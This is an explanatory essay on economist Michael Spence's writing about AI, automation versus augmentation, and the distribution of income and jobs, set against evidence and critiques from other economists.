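# Michael Spence on AI and Work: Augmentation, Automation and the Distribution of Income

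## Spence's account of automation and work up to 2022

Michael Spence is an economist who shared the 2001 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *A. Michael Spence*, he contributed the theory of signaling, with education as its main example. An employer cannot directly see how productive an applicant will be, but a degree is useful evidence if productive people find degrees easier to earn than others do. Spence was dean of Stanford's business school in the 1990s, and from 2006 he chaired the Commission on Growth and Development, an independent body that the World Bank set up. His writing on technology and workers draws mostly on this later interest in growth and employment.

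Spence (2022) defines two terms central to his argument in *Automation, Augmentation, Value Creation & the Distribution of Income & Wealth*, an essay for the journal Daedalus. Automation means that a machine performs a task in place of a person, without human intervention. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more productive at their work. The two often occur together. For example, a program that takes over an accountant's arithmetic automates that task and makes the accountant more productive.

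Spence also divides the economy into tradable and non-tradable sectors. The tradable sector consists of industries whose output firms can sell abroad, such as most manufacturing and a growing share of business services. The non-tradable sector, which includes hospitality, construction and most health care, produces goods and services that people use locally. The line between the sectors moves; computer support, for example, was a local service until the internet let firms provide it from another country.

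### Where the jobs were, and who gained

Spence and Hlatshwayo used that division in a 2011 working paper, *The Evolving Structure of the American Economy and the Employment Challenge*, which sorted US industries into tradable and non-tradable parts and followed both from 1990 to 2008. They judged tradability mainly by how geographically concentrated an industry was. Retail shops and dry cleaners are everywhere, so they must serve customers on the spot, while mining is concentrated in a few places and has to ship its output. They used trade figures and common sense to correct the odd cases.

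Over those years, the US economy added 27.3 million jobs to a base of 121.9 million, and 26.7 million of the new jobs were non-tradable. Government and health care together added 10.4 million. Tradable employment barely grew, because gains in finance, consulting and computer systems design only slightly exceeded losses in manufacturing and farming.

The new jobs were appearing in the non-tradable sector, where income had less room to grow. Spence and Hlatshwayo calculated value added per job, which is an industry's sales minus the goods and services it buys in, divided by its number of jobs. This figure tracks income closely. It rose from almost $80,000 to $121,000 in the tradable sector, but only from about $70,000 to $80,000 in the non-tradable sector. Electronics probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the calculation uses 2005 prices, and computers had become so cheap by then that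 the electronics output of 1990 looks tiny.

Spence and Hlatshwayo gave globalization the larger role in this. The lower-value stages of manufacturing had moved to emerging economies, while the higher-value stages had stayed. They saw no market failure, since multinational firms were doing their job efficiently, but they were concerned about who bore the economic costs. They also forecast that job growth in the non-tradable sector would slow, and called major employment problems in the near future "a certainty". That prediction now looks wrong, as Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, count more than 19 million additional US jobs between 2013 and 2023.

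Automation became central to Spence's account in July 2014, when Foreign Affairs published *New World Order*, an essay he wrote with Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The three pointed out that the assembly work American firms had sent to China was exactly the routine work that robots do well, and wrote that "offshoring is often only a way station on the road to automation". Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, employed more than a million people in China and was already installing robots there.

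The three authors expected cheap labor to lose out, and they did not expect ordinary capital to gain for long either. Markets pay the most for whatever input is scarcest. Firms can copy software at almost no cost, and each copy lowers the value of existing capital. People with new ideas remain scarce, and digital copying allows one good idea to serve a whole market. The authors called this superstar-based technical change, to distinguish it from change that favors skilled workers or capital. Incomes then follow a power law, in which a few people take most of the rewards and the majority earn less than the average. Their example was Instagram, which 14 people built and sold within a year and a half for nearly three-quarters of a billion dollars.

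The evidence for the superstar part of the argument was weaker than the evidence that labor was losing ground. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited figures showing that labor's share of US income averaged 64.3 percent from 1947 to 2000 and fell to 57.8 percent in the third quarter of 2010, as one would expect if capital were gaining at labor's expense. Their evidence for superstars was Instagram, entertainers, and the pay of chief executives, which rose from 70 times other workers' pay in 1990 to 300 times in 2005. They granted that taxes, changing norms and luck had helped cause that rise.

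### Machines in the control layer

The Daedalus essay is mostly about the workers in the middle. Spence starts from the industrial revolution, when people also feared that there would not be enough jobs. Mechanization caused temporary unemployment because workers needed time to learn new skills, firms needed time to install new production systems, and the extra income took time to raise demand. Over the longer run, unemployment did not become permanent because higher incomes raised the demand for goods and services and people chose to work fewer hours as they grew richer.

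Spence is unwilling to assume that this will happen again, because the new machines do a different kind of work. Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, but people still decided what the machines did, in what order and when. Spence allows for exceptions, such as looms that wove patterns automatically. A large part of any economy consists of gathering and recording information, coordinating activity, making transactions and taking decisions. Spence calls this the information, coordination and decision layer, and describes it as the control mechanism of the market system. Before programmable computers, machines did almost none of this work. For about sixty years, computers have replaced people in some of these tasks and assisted them in others.

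Spence's evidence that this layer is big comes from the pandemic. Digital networks had made it possible to do much of this work without people being in the same place, so economies kept running while people stayed at home. This shows how much of the economy is information work. It is weaker support for the idea that automating such work will hurt workers more than mechanization did, and Spence says only that the territory is uncharted.

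For most of those sixty years, computers could take over a task only if somebody wrote the instructions. Spence calls a task codifiable if people can do it and can also describe its logical steps precisely enough to write them as code. He had used the same test in a 2016 interview, Asia Global Institute's *In Conversation with Michael Spence*, where he explained that "routine" work means codifiable work, in offices as much as in factories. Such work is not necessarily easy, because the sequence of steps can be long, with many branches and conditions.

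Many things that people do effortlessly, such as recognizing a face or following a conversation, fail the second half of the test because nobody can write down the rules for doing them. This held back artificial intelligence for decades. Machine learning got past the obstacle with what Spence calls an end run. Programmers stopped looking for the rules of image recognition and instead gave algorithms millions of images from which to extract patterns, and the predictions became steadily more accurate. Speech and translation followed. A task is therefore no longer safe from automation just because people cannot say exactly how they do it.

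### How workers adjust

Spence bases his account of how automation affects people on the older, code-based wave, because that is the one with data. Jobs made up largely of routine tasks began to decline, noticeably faster from around 2000. Many of them paid middling wages, so the first effect was job polarization, a fall in middle-income jobs relative to jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale.

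This account has good support as history. *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (2012) traces the polarization of US employment and wages between 1980 and 2005 to the falling cost of automating routine, codifiable tasks, combined with consumers' taste for variety. But the account was out of date as a description of the United States in 2022. Deming and colleagues find strong polarization from 2000 to 2010, weaker polarization until 2016 and none after that. Between 2016 and 2022, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4. The pandemic accounts for some of the fall in low-paid occupations, but low-paid service jobs had stopped growing by the early 2010s.

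What does a bookkeeper or machine operator do when the job goes? Spence describes the sequence as follows.

1. Displaced workers look for jobs that use the skills they already have. Those jobs are shrinking, so the search fails for many of them.
2. They put having a job first and take work that demands less skill, or skill they can pick up quickly, such as part-time gig work. Often it pays less.
3. In the national statistics, unemployment may hardly move. The distribution of income gets worse.
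4. More slowly, people invest in the skills that better-paid, non-routine jobs require. How quickly they manage it depends on employers, schools and government programs.

The last step partly undoes the damage. More people have sought-after skills, so the pay premium for those skills shrinks, and fewer people compete for low-skill work, so wages for that work rise.

Spence does not quantify these effects, but other researchers have measured some of them. The evidence is strongest for the move to lower-paid work. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skill requirements in online job advertisements to identify occupations that increasingly required computer and software knowledge, and compared this with what workers earned after losing a job. Technological change accounted for 45 percent of the fall in earnings. Workers without the new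 skills moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use the skills they had. This mechanism differs slightly from Spence's, in which the old job disappears. Many of the workers Braxton and Taska describe lost out because their old occupation still existed but now required skills they lacked.

Retraining looks promising for workers exposed to AI. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues compared workers in 1.9 million spells of publicly funded US job training from 2012 to 2024 with similar workers who received only help with job searching. They report that, for people from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 by 2022–2024. Most of the gain so far has come from moving into work less exposed to AI, and a smaller part from learning skills that complement AI. This fits poorly with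 Spence's view that the transition should end by turning automation into augmentation.

### Why the harm may last

Training takes money and time. Spence argues that automation pushes some middle earners down the income scale, where they have less to spend on the skills that would bring them back up. The problem is worse where good public education and training are scarce. Income distribution therefore both results from the transition and affects how it goes. Spence concludes that policies to reduce high inequality will also help people change jobs, even if they weren't designed to. Without such policies, he thinks a difficult transition could trap people on lower incomes.

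The loop may be weaker in the AI wave, at least in the United States. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9 percent of the workforce, and scores each on characteristics that help workers through a job change. Exposure to AI is positively correlated with the capacity to adapt, so many of the people whose tasks AI can do are relatively well placed to change jobs. Because the correlation is across occupations, some exposed workers may still have nothing to fall back on, and Spence's argument is about these workers.

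Spence says "we do not know" whether retraining would eventually cancel out the damage, because nobody can say how far a whole population's skills can be converted into other skills. He leans toward pessimism. Technological change had shifted income toward the top, where it had stayed even with retraining well under way. The technology also keeps advancing, so the skills people need change while they train. In his notes he adds that no result in economics guarantees a socially acceptable distribution of income, that lower-paid workers have been losing bargaining power, and that wealth influences the policies that might help them. But he also notes that markets reward equipment that is easier to use, as they did when screens with icons and windows replaced typed commands, and easier equipment leaves people with less to learn.

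Spence stated his priority most plainly in a 2021 Jordan Times column that anticipated the essay, *Winners and losers in the digital transformation of work*. He wrote that people should probably worry less about large-scale permanent unemployment and more about rising inequality and its political effects. Ten years earlier, he and Hlatshwayo had worried about both unemployment and inequality.

### What AI would add

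Spence published the essay in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. He said it was too soon to know whose work AI would disrupt, but guessed that the disruption would spread across the income scale instead of falling mainly on the middle. At the top, he expected research and high-end professional services to change a great deal as machines automated key tasks and so augmented the professionals who had done them. Early studies of which tasks AI can perform also suggest a broad reach. Deming and colleagues cite one that found machine learning suited to tasks in low-, middle- and high-paid jobs. Such studies measure what machines could do, which is quite different from what employers will have them do.

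Spence considered garment and assembly workers in poor countries, who are at the bottom of the global income scale. Countries without natural resources have usually begun to grow by exporting labor-intensive goods, a strategy that depends on low wages and creates many jobs. If robots can sew and assemble, wages matter much less to a firm choosing where to build a factory, and the strategy loses its main advantage. Spence linked this to what the economist Dani Rodrik calls premature deindustrialization, and could not identify another source of growth that would clearly work as well. He saw some benefit for these countries in mobile internet and digital start-ups, but did not present them as a full replacement.

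Spence was much more optimistic about middle-income countries. Most had already moved beyond labor-intensive manufacturing, and digital services there were creating considerably more jobs than they destroyed. Online lenders and payment systems could also reach people whom banks had ignored because they had no financial records.

The essay ends with the point that whether a machine counts as automation or augmentation depends on the unit of analysis. For a worker, automation can eliminate the job, though more commonly it replaces part of the job and changes the rest. For a factory, the same machine is a tool that raises productivity, much as a steam engine did. The goal of turning automation into augmentation is therefore met at the level of the factory as soon as the machine is running, and it requires something of employers and governments only if the unit is the person. Spence does not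 say which unit he means, although his concern with displaced workers suggests it is the person.

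## Generative AI and the case for spreading it widely, 2023 to 2024

Spence's 2022 essay was mostly about how digital technology might harm workers. Over the next two years he wrote more about how AI could help them, because he thought generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, had changed what was possible.

Earlier AI worked best on a single well-defined job, such as recognizing speech, and could not detect a change of subject. In *AI and the Productivity Imperative* (Diplomatic Courier, August 2023), Spence argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had overcome this limit. A person can ask one about inflation and then have it write a program, without announcing the change of subject. Because the models respond to ordinary language, people need no technical training to use them.

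In *AI's Promise for the Global Economy*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine Finance & Development, Spence (2024) called AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is useful in every sector and type of work. He thinks only such technologies can raise productivity across a whole economy.

Spence made the fullest version of the argument with James Manyika in *The Coming AI Economic Revolution*, an essay in the November/December 2023 issue of Foreign Affairs. Manyika was Google's senior vice president of research, technology and society, and had led the McKinsey Global Institute until 2022 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). Google sells the technology that the essay urges governments to spread, and some of the essay's largest numbers come from McKinsey, including an estimate that generative AI could add more than $4 trillion a year to the world economy. Manyika and Spence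 themselves expected such projections to exceed actual results in the near term.

They wanted policy to do three things:

- promote AI that augments people instead of simply replacing them;
- spread AI as widely as possible, especially to industries with low productivity;
- make sure that firms reorganize their work so that they benefit from it.

Manyika and Spence also cared about how productivity rises. Productivity is output per hour of work, so it goes up when the same staff produce more or when fewer staff produce the same amount. They wanted the gains to come mainly from higher output.

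### The digital assistant

Spence expected people to use AI mostly as an assistant. In a hospital, for example, a system could listen to doctors on their rounds, draft the notes and point out anything the doctors had missed. The staff would then check the result. Manyika and Spence cited estimates that doctors spend about a third of their time writing reports, and that such a system could cut that time by up to 80 percent.

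One main reason Manyika and Spence expected people to stay involved was that language models make mistakes. One model wrote an article on inflation and added a reading list with five articles and books that do not exist. They thought better training data would only partly solve this, because the models work with probabilities and can answer the same question differently each time. This reason gets weaker as models become more reliable, and they said only that firms could not do without people "any time soon".

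Spence's evidence that AI assistants help workers comes mainly from one study of customer service. The published version, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), uses data on 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and served small businesses in the United States. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

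Only two people ran the training sessions for the tool, so agents on the same team got it in different months. This let the researchers compare how output changed for agents after they got the tool with how it changed for agents who did not have it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and that the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents also improved faster with the tool. After two months, they did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

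Spence quoted an average productivity gain of 14 percent, the figure in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' working paper of April 2023. He and Manyika also wrote that everyone with the assistant had become more productive, which is not true of the most skilled agents.

Manyika and Spence called the narrowing of the gap a leveling-up effect, and thought it would probably appear in many parts of the economy. They compared it with taxi driving in London, where phone maps had reduced the advantage of drivers who had spent months or years learning the streets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could test whether people learn from such a tool or only rely on it, because the software they studied sometimes failed. During outages, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned something, though the estimates are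 noisy because outages were rare.

A newer experiment supports part of the leveling-up claim. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, some of whom were randomly assigned an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Random assignment makes the comparison more reliable than in the earlier study, where managers chose who got the tool first. Agents with low past ratings again gained the most, but the top fifth saw their ratings fall and more of their customers come back with the same problem. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the best agents did worse, not only because weaker agents improved.

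Both studies are about customer service, and the software company's products were fairly stable, so past conversations were a good guide to new ones. An assistant may help less in a job where the problems keep changing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on wages. Managers told them that agents may have earned larger bonuses with the tool, but that firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. A less experienced worker can therefore become much more productive but earn more only for a short time.

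### The Turing Trap

Manyika and Spence worried that companies would build AI to replace people even where AI that assists them would be more valuable. They took the idea from Brynjolfsson's essay *The Turing Trap* (2022), which appeared in the same issue of Daedalus as an essay by Spence. The title refers to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation.

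Brynjolfsson argues that workers whose knowledge a firm cannot do without can insist on a share of the income and a say in decisions. If a machine can imitate them, they lose this bargaining power, because the knowledge now belongs to whoever owns the machine. A government could still tax the owners and share out the money. But concentrated wealth tends to bring political influence, so the people who received the money would depend on the owners' goodwill. The trap is that people without power would then have no way to improve their position.

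Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers, managers and lawmakers all push the economy toward this outcome. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace a person with a machine than to redesign a business. And US lawmakers tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

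Spence uses a much narrower version. In Foreign Affairs, he and Manyika described the trap as an industry bias toward automation, which arises because developers measure their systems against human performance. Their remedy was for funders to avoid concentrating on human-like AI and to support more research on tools that augment people. By 2024 Spence was calling the trap "automation bias", by which he meant a tendency in the media, business and government to see AI as a replacement for people. (Researchers more often use that phrase for people's habit of trusting a machine's advice too much.)

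The narrower version makes the problem look easier to solve. If people just have the wrong idea about AI, good examples of augmentation might change their minds. But if firms automate because it is cheaper and the tax system rewards it, they will keep automating even when they understand what AI could do for their workers. Spence mentioned workers' loss of bargaining power in the notes to his 2022 essay, but it is not part of the 2024 article.

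Brynjolfsson also gives a good example of why firms need to reorganize, which Manyika and Spence discussed in little detail. If Jeff Bezos had simply put robot cashiers in existing bookstores, costs would have fallen a little. Amazon instead changed how people find, judge and buy books, which created far more value. Changes on that scale affect everyone in a firm, and Manyika and Spence wanted companies and policymakers to consult employees, who might otherwise resist AI.

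### Why AI might not spread by itself

Spence and Hlatshwayo had found that almost all new US jobs before 2008 were in the non-tradable sector, where value added per job grew slowly. Spence's case for diffusion, the spread of AI across industries and firms of all sizes, is partly an answer to that problem. Spence gives these average rates of US productivity growth before and after the financial crisis:

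| | 1998–2007 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1.68% | 0.38% |
| Tradable sector | 4.27% | 1.23% |
| Non-tradable services | 0.73% | about zero |

The tradable sector employs less than a quarter of US workers, so most people worked in industries where productivity had almost stopped growing. A boom confined to technology and finance would do little to change that. But productivity growth fell by about 3 percentage points in the tradable sector and by only 0.7 points in non-tradable services, so the figures are better evidence of where most workers could use a productivity gain than of what caused the slowdown.

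Spence expected technology and finance companies to invest heavily in AI anyway. He was concerned about small firms in every industry, and about government, health care, construction and hospitality, which employ many people and tend to adopt technology late. His evidence was the previous wave of digital technology, when leading firms pulled ahead of their competitors and finance adopted the technology faster than health care. Small firms may not be able to afford to experiment with AI and learn how it could help them. The price of AI also depends on competition among the few companies with enough computing power to train large models. Spence thought it "possible or even likely" that some industries would fall behind if governments left the spread of AI entirely to the market.

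The earlier wave may be a poor guide because generative AI, as Spence emphasizes, is much easier to use than older business software. Some industries may also lag because the technology does not yet offer them much. In Foreign Affairs, Manyika and Spence expected the productivity gains to be concentrated in white-collar work, and thought that comparable gains in industry would require major advances in robotics. If so, a policy to spread generative AI could help a lot with hospital paperwork while doing very little for bricklaying.

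Spence also complained that governments were paying too little attention to spreading AI widely. He and Manyika wrote in 2023 that most of the effort was going into preventing harm. Manyika took the dangers seriously, and in May of that year had signed an open letter calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. A year later, Spence described policies on access, diffusion and skills as weak compared with the "intense focus" on misuse.

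He wanted to strengthen these policies while keeping the rules against misuse. His suggestions included effective competition policy, more computing power for researchers outside the big companies, attention to small firms and lagging industries, and retraining. He did not estimate what these measures would cost or how much they would speed up the spread of AI.

### Jobs that change

In Foreign Affairs, Manyika and Spence cited estimates that roughly 10 percent of occupations would decline over the next couple of decades because machines could do nearly all of their tasks. In about two-thirds of occupations, they expected AI to augment around a third of the tasks on average without eliminating the occupation.

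Manyika and Spence thought large-scale unemployment was unlikely because people usually buy more of something when higher productivity makes it cheaper, and somebody has to produce the extra output. How much more they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Manyika and Spence expected total employment to change little as long as the economy kept growing.

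Spence made a similar forecast in 2024. He expected some people to lose their jobs and others to find work in new ones, but thought the greatest impact would be on the workers in between, whose jobs "will not necessarily vanish, but they will change". He expected the change to be disruptive, since people would need different skills and firms would have to reorganize. He also guessed that AI might begin to have a meaningful effect on labor productivity by the end of the decade.

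AI can change a job for most of the people who do it and still eliminate it for some. The customer-service agents did much the same work with the assistant's help, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the company could now handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. It would need fewer agents unless better service led customers to ask for more help, which the study could not measure.

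Manyika and Spence's main evidence that AI helps less experienced workers comes from call centers, where they thought AI could also push down wages and even cause a net loss of jobs. They suggested income support for workers during the transition.

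## The 2025 case for steering AI toward augmentation

In 2023 and 2024, Spence worried mainly that AI would not spread widely enough. By 2025 he was also asking whether workers would gain if it did. In *Can AI Deliver Broad-Based Prosperity?*, a July column for the commentary service Project Syndicate, Spence (2025) still expected large productivity gains, because AI was becoming cheaper and more capable and early case studies were encouraging. But he thought broad benefits for jobs and incomes were far from guaranteed. They would depend on which tools developers build and on what happens in the job market once those tools raise productivity.

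### Testing people and AI together

Spence's argument about tools starts with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Most give a model a question and score its answer, with no person involved. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) object to this because benchmarks direct research. If labs compete on how well models do human tasks by themselves, they will get better at building models that do so. Spence adopted their point that many benchmarks favor automation and few include people.

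Haupt and Brynjolfsson want researchers to make more use of centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and receive a joint score. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, whoever designs such a test has to settle three things:

- who the person is, and what training they may have;
- what the person and the model can each see and do;
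- how to score the result, including any limits on time and computing.

The team's performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The tester measures the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the two together, f(K, L).

Suppose a person scores 60 alone, a model scores 70 alone, and together they score 85, which is 25 points above the person's score and 15 above the model's. A second model might score 75 alone but only 80 with the person. An ordinary benchmark, which tests models alone, would rank the second model higher, even though the person does better with the first.

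A centaur evaluation can also give an employer a reason to automate. If a model scores 85 both alone and with a person, the person adds nothing to the score. The evaluation can identify models that assist people well, but it cannot ensure that a person and a model together are worth more than the model alone.

There is some evidence that the two rankings differ. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had AI models do seven realistic work tasks and also write guidance for a weaker model that then did the same tasks. The models' rankings as workers and as helpers were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks the best worker was not the best helper. The guidance often failed to help or did harm, and on three tasks the weaker model did best without any. But the help went to an AI model, and AI models judged the work, so the results may not carry over to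 people, who can ignore bad advice.

Tests with real people are slow and expensive, which is one reason they are rare. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers test a model first alone, then with AI models that simulate users, and finally, close to release, with real people. They acknowledge that simulated users probably lack much of the tiredness, emotion and bias of real ones. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's idea is also still mostly a proposal, since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its own centaur evaluations are in preparation.

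In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) have since compared a standard collection of multiple-choice AI tests with a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. Very few of the test questions had much to do with the kinds of work that workers wanted AI to improve. The survey also showed that workers welcome some automation, especially of tedious tasks.

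### Spence's proposals for AI development

Spence wanted funders of basic AI research, including governments, to emphasize augmentation, and he wanted private developers to have incentives to build augmenting tools. He pointed to competitions run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency. In some, robots enhanced people's physical abilities; in others, people controlled robots in complex and fast-changing surroundings. He did not say what form the incentives should take or who would decide which tools qualified.

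Spence still saw a role for automation. His column also praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold took over slow, labor-intensive work, but Spence thought its purpose was to advance biomedical science more than to replace people. In *Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on how AI is redefining the global economy* (2025), an October interview with the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, he called for a "reasonable balance between automation and augmentation" within each country, and for incentives that tilt the development of tools toward augmentation. He did not say how a government would know when it had the balance right.

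Research funding may not steer AI very far toward augmentation. The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that the US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research and development from 2022 to 2024. They think this is enough to make a difference, but they also note that industry hired nearly 70 percent of new US PhDs in AI in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

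A government can also influence AI through what it buys. Public insurance programs pay for 43 percent of US health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of electronic health records. About 10 percent of US hospitals had them in 2009, when Congress introduced payments and penalties to encourage their use, and nearly all had them within a decade. Health care and education employ many people in the non-tradable sector, where Spence most wants AI to spread, so public purchasing would suit his aims well, though he does not mention it in the column.

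Incentives for developers may also fail if their customers don't want tools that augment workers. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that some firms automate to weaken well-paid workers' bargaining position, even when this lowers productivity. Developers will keep building tools for such firms whatever the benchmarks measure. One remedy Acemoglu and colleagues propose is to tax spending on workers and spending on equipment or software equally, which would change what employers want to buy.

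### Why higher productivity can cost jobs

Spence put about 20 percent of US workers in the tradable sector and almost 80 percent in the non-tradable sector. Of the tradable-sector workers, 40 percent work in manufacturing and 60 percent in services. He feared that AI would widen the gap in productivity and income between the tradable and non-tradable sectors.

Spence and Hlatshwayo's figures for 2008 roughly illustrate how this could happen. Value added per job was $121,000 in the tradable sector and about $80,000 in the non-tradable sector. If AI raised the tradable figure by 20 percent and left the other unchanged, the gap would grow from $41,000 to about $65,000 per job. But value added across the whole economy would rise by just 5 or 6 percent, because only a fifth of workers are in the tradable sector.

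Spence therefore wanted AI to reach lower- and middle-income jobs within both sectors. A tool that helped only surgeons would bring AI into health care but still increase inequality.

Some people can lose their jobs even when useful tools reach everyone. Higher productivity lowers costs, and competition then lowers prices. Spence's rule is that an industry loses jobs if the price elasticity of demand for its product is less than one, because sales then grow by less than productivity does. Industries with elasticities above one add jobs.

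This illustration, which is not Spence's, shows where the rule comes from. Suppose an industry employs 100 people, has no costs except labor, and passes all savings on to customers. AI makes each worker A times as productive, and the elasticity of demand is e.

1. Each unit of output now takes 1/A as much labor, so the price falls to 1/A of what it was.
2. Customers respond by buying A^e times as much.
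3. Employment is output multiplied by the labor needed for each unit, so it changes by a factor of A^e × 1/A, or A^(e−1).

If workers become 50 percent more productive, A is 1.5 and the price falls by a third:

| Elasticity (e) | Rise in sales | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 82 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 122 |

In practice, the elasticity usually has to be higher than one to save the jobs, because labor is not the only cost. If labor makes up half of the industry's costs and the other costs per unit stay the same, the price falls by only a sixth. With an elasticity of 1.5, the industry would then have 88 jobs instead of 122, and it would need an elasticity of about 2.2 to keep all 100. If firms keep some of the savings as profit, the required elasticity is even higher.

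The formula also gives the same result whether the productivity gain came from automation or augmentation. If a tool lets each accountant serve 50 percent more clients, and clients do not want much more accounting, some accountants will lose their jobs even though the tool was designed to help them. The elasticity of demand that Spence describes therefore limits what his proposals for AI development can achieve.

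Spence expected other industries to take on workers, but not smoothly, as the automation of routine jobs had already shown. He saw a real risk that, for a while, more people would want work than employers wanted to hire. That would weaken workers' bargaining power and could hold down pay even for people whose jobs were safe.

His remedies included income support and help with learning new skills, and he thought AI tools would probably be useful for that learning. He also wanted governments to create demand for labor, as they did after the Great Depression. The United States has fallen behind on infrastructure, so building and upgrading it would meet a need while providing good jobs during the transition. This is an important addition to retraining, which makes people better candidates for vacancies without creating more of them.

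Construction is a sensible place to create jobs, since Manyika and Spence had expected generative AI to raise productivity mostly in white-collar work. But for the same reason, many of the people who lose jobs to AI will be office workers without construction skills. Infrastructure projects could still help them indirectly by drawing other applicants away from the jobs they seek. Large projects also take years to plan, so governments would have to start before the job losses began. Spence did not estimate how much building would be needed or what it would cost.

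### Whether augmentation is the right target

Spence's proposals assume that tools designed for augmentation are better for workers than tools designed for automation. University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb disagree in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argue that developers cannot judge whether a tool will help labor by whether it copies something people do, because "one worker's automation is another's augmentation".

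They make the argument with a simple model. A job requires two tasks. Only some workers are good at the first, while anybody can do the second. Splitting the job between two people causes coordination problems, so firms hire only the skilled workers, who do both tasks. When AI automates the first task, the skilled workers lose their wage premium, but everybody else can now do the job. If there are enough such people and the AI is cheap enough, employment and total wages both rise. In medicine, for example, AI that diagnoses illness might reduce what doctors earn but let nurses do much more.

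The result depends on how many people lack the scarce skill. If every worker already has it, automating the task brings in nobody new, and wages can fall. The model also leaves out the falling prices in Spence's argument, because it assumes that the industry can sell all its extra output at the same price. That assumption is least plausible where demand is inelastic.

Taxi driving, which Manyika and Spence had used as an example of leveling up, shows both the gains and the losses. Phone maps and ride-hailing apps let almost anyone with a car compete with professional drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 170 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. The newcomers presumably preferred the work to their alternatives, but the established drivers' skill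 lost much of its value.

Agrawal and colleagues also give examples of augmentation that increased inequality. Computers and the internet let people do things that nobody could do before, but they mainly benefited well-educated workers who were already well paid. Agrawal and colleagues admit that other people would call the same technologies automation, which is partly their point. They even classify the customer-service assistant, Spence's leading example of augmentation, as automation, because it does what the best agents already did.

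Agrawal and colleagues suggest that developers look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. They say it remains to be seen whether their examples are typical, and whether the owners of AI will leave much of the gain to workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues share more of Spence's hopes for steering AI, but they think augmentation is too broad a target. They distinguish five types of technology:

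| Type | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper that lets electricians work faster | Pay may rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A better model of the same cable stripper | Pay may rise or fall |
| Automating | A robot that installs the cables | Electricians' expertise loses value |
| Expertise-leveling | A sensor that lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory test | Less expert workers usually gain; experts may lose |
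| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks, which need new kinds of expertise to install | Workers' expertise gains value |

They call only the last type, tools that create new work, unambiguously good for workers. A faster cable stripper can lower electricians' pay if the price of their work falls by more than their output rises. This is close to Spence's elasticity argument, applied to pay instead of jobs. What Spence calls augmentation could include tools that speed up existing work, let novices compete with experts, or create new work, and these have quite different effects on wages.

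Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first uses cameras and sensors to guide anybody who can handle basic tools through a repair, so airlines would no longer need trained mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. The second advises trained mechanics on difficult faults and helps them learn, although it helps beginners compete with more experienced colleagues. The third prepares aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with growing demand and almost no established workers to displace.

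A centaur evaluation could easily favor the first tool. Someone who could not repair an aircraft alone could do it with the AI's help, so their score would rise enormously. It would rise less if the tester chose certified mechanics, but the score still would not show what airlines would pay them afterwards. To find out whether a tool is good for workers, researchers would also have to measure wages and employment after firms adopt it.

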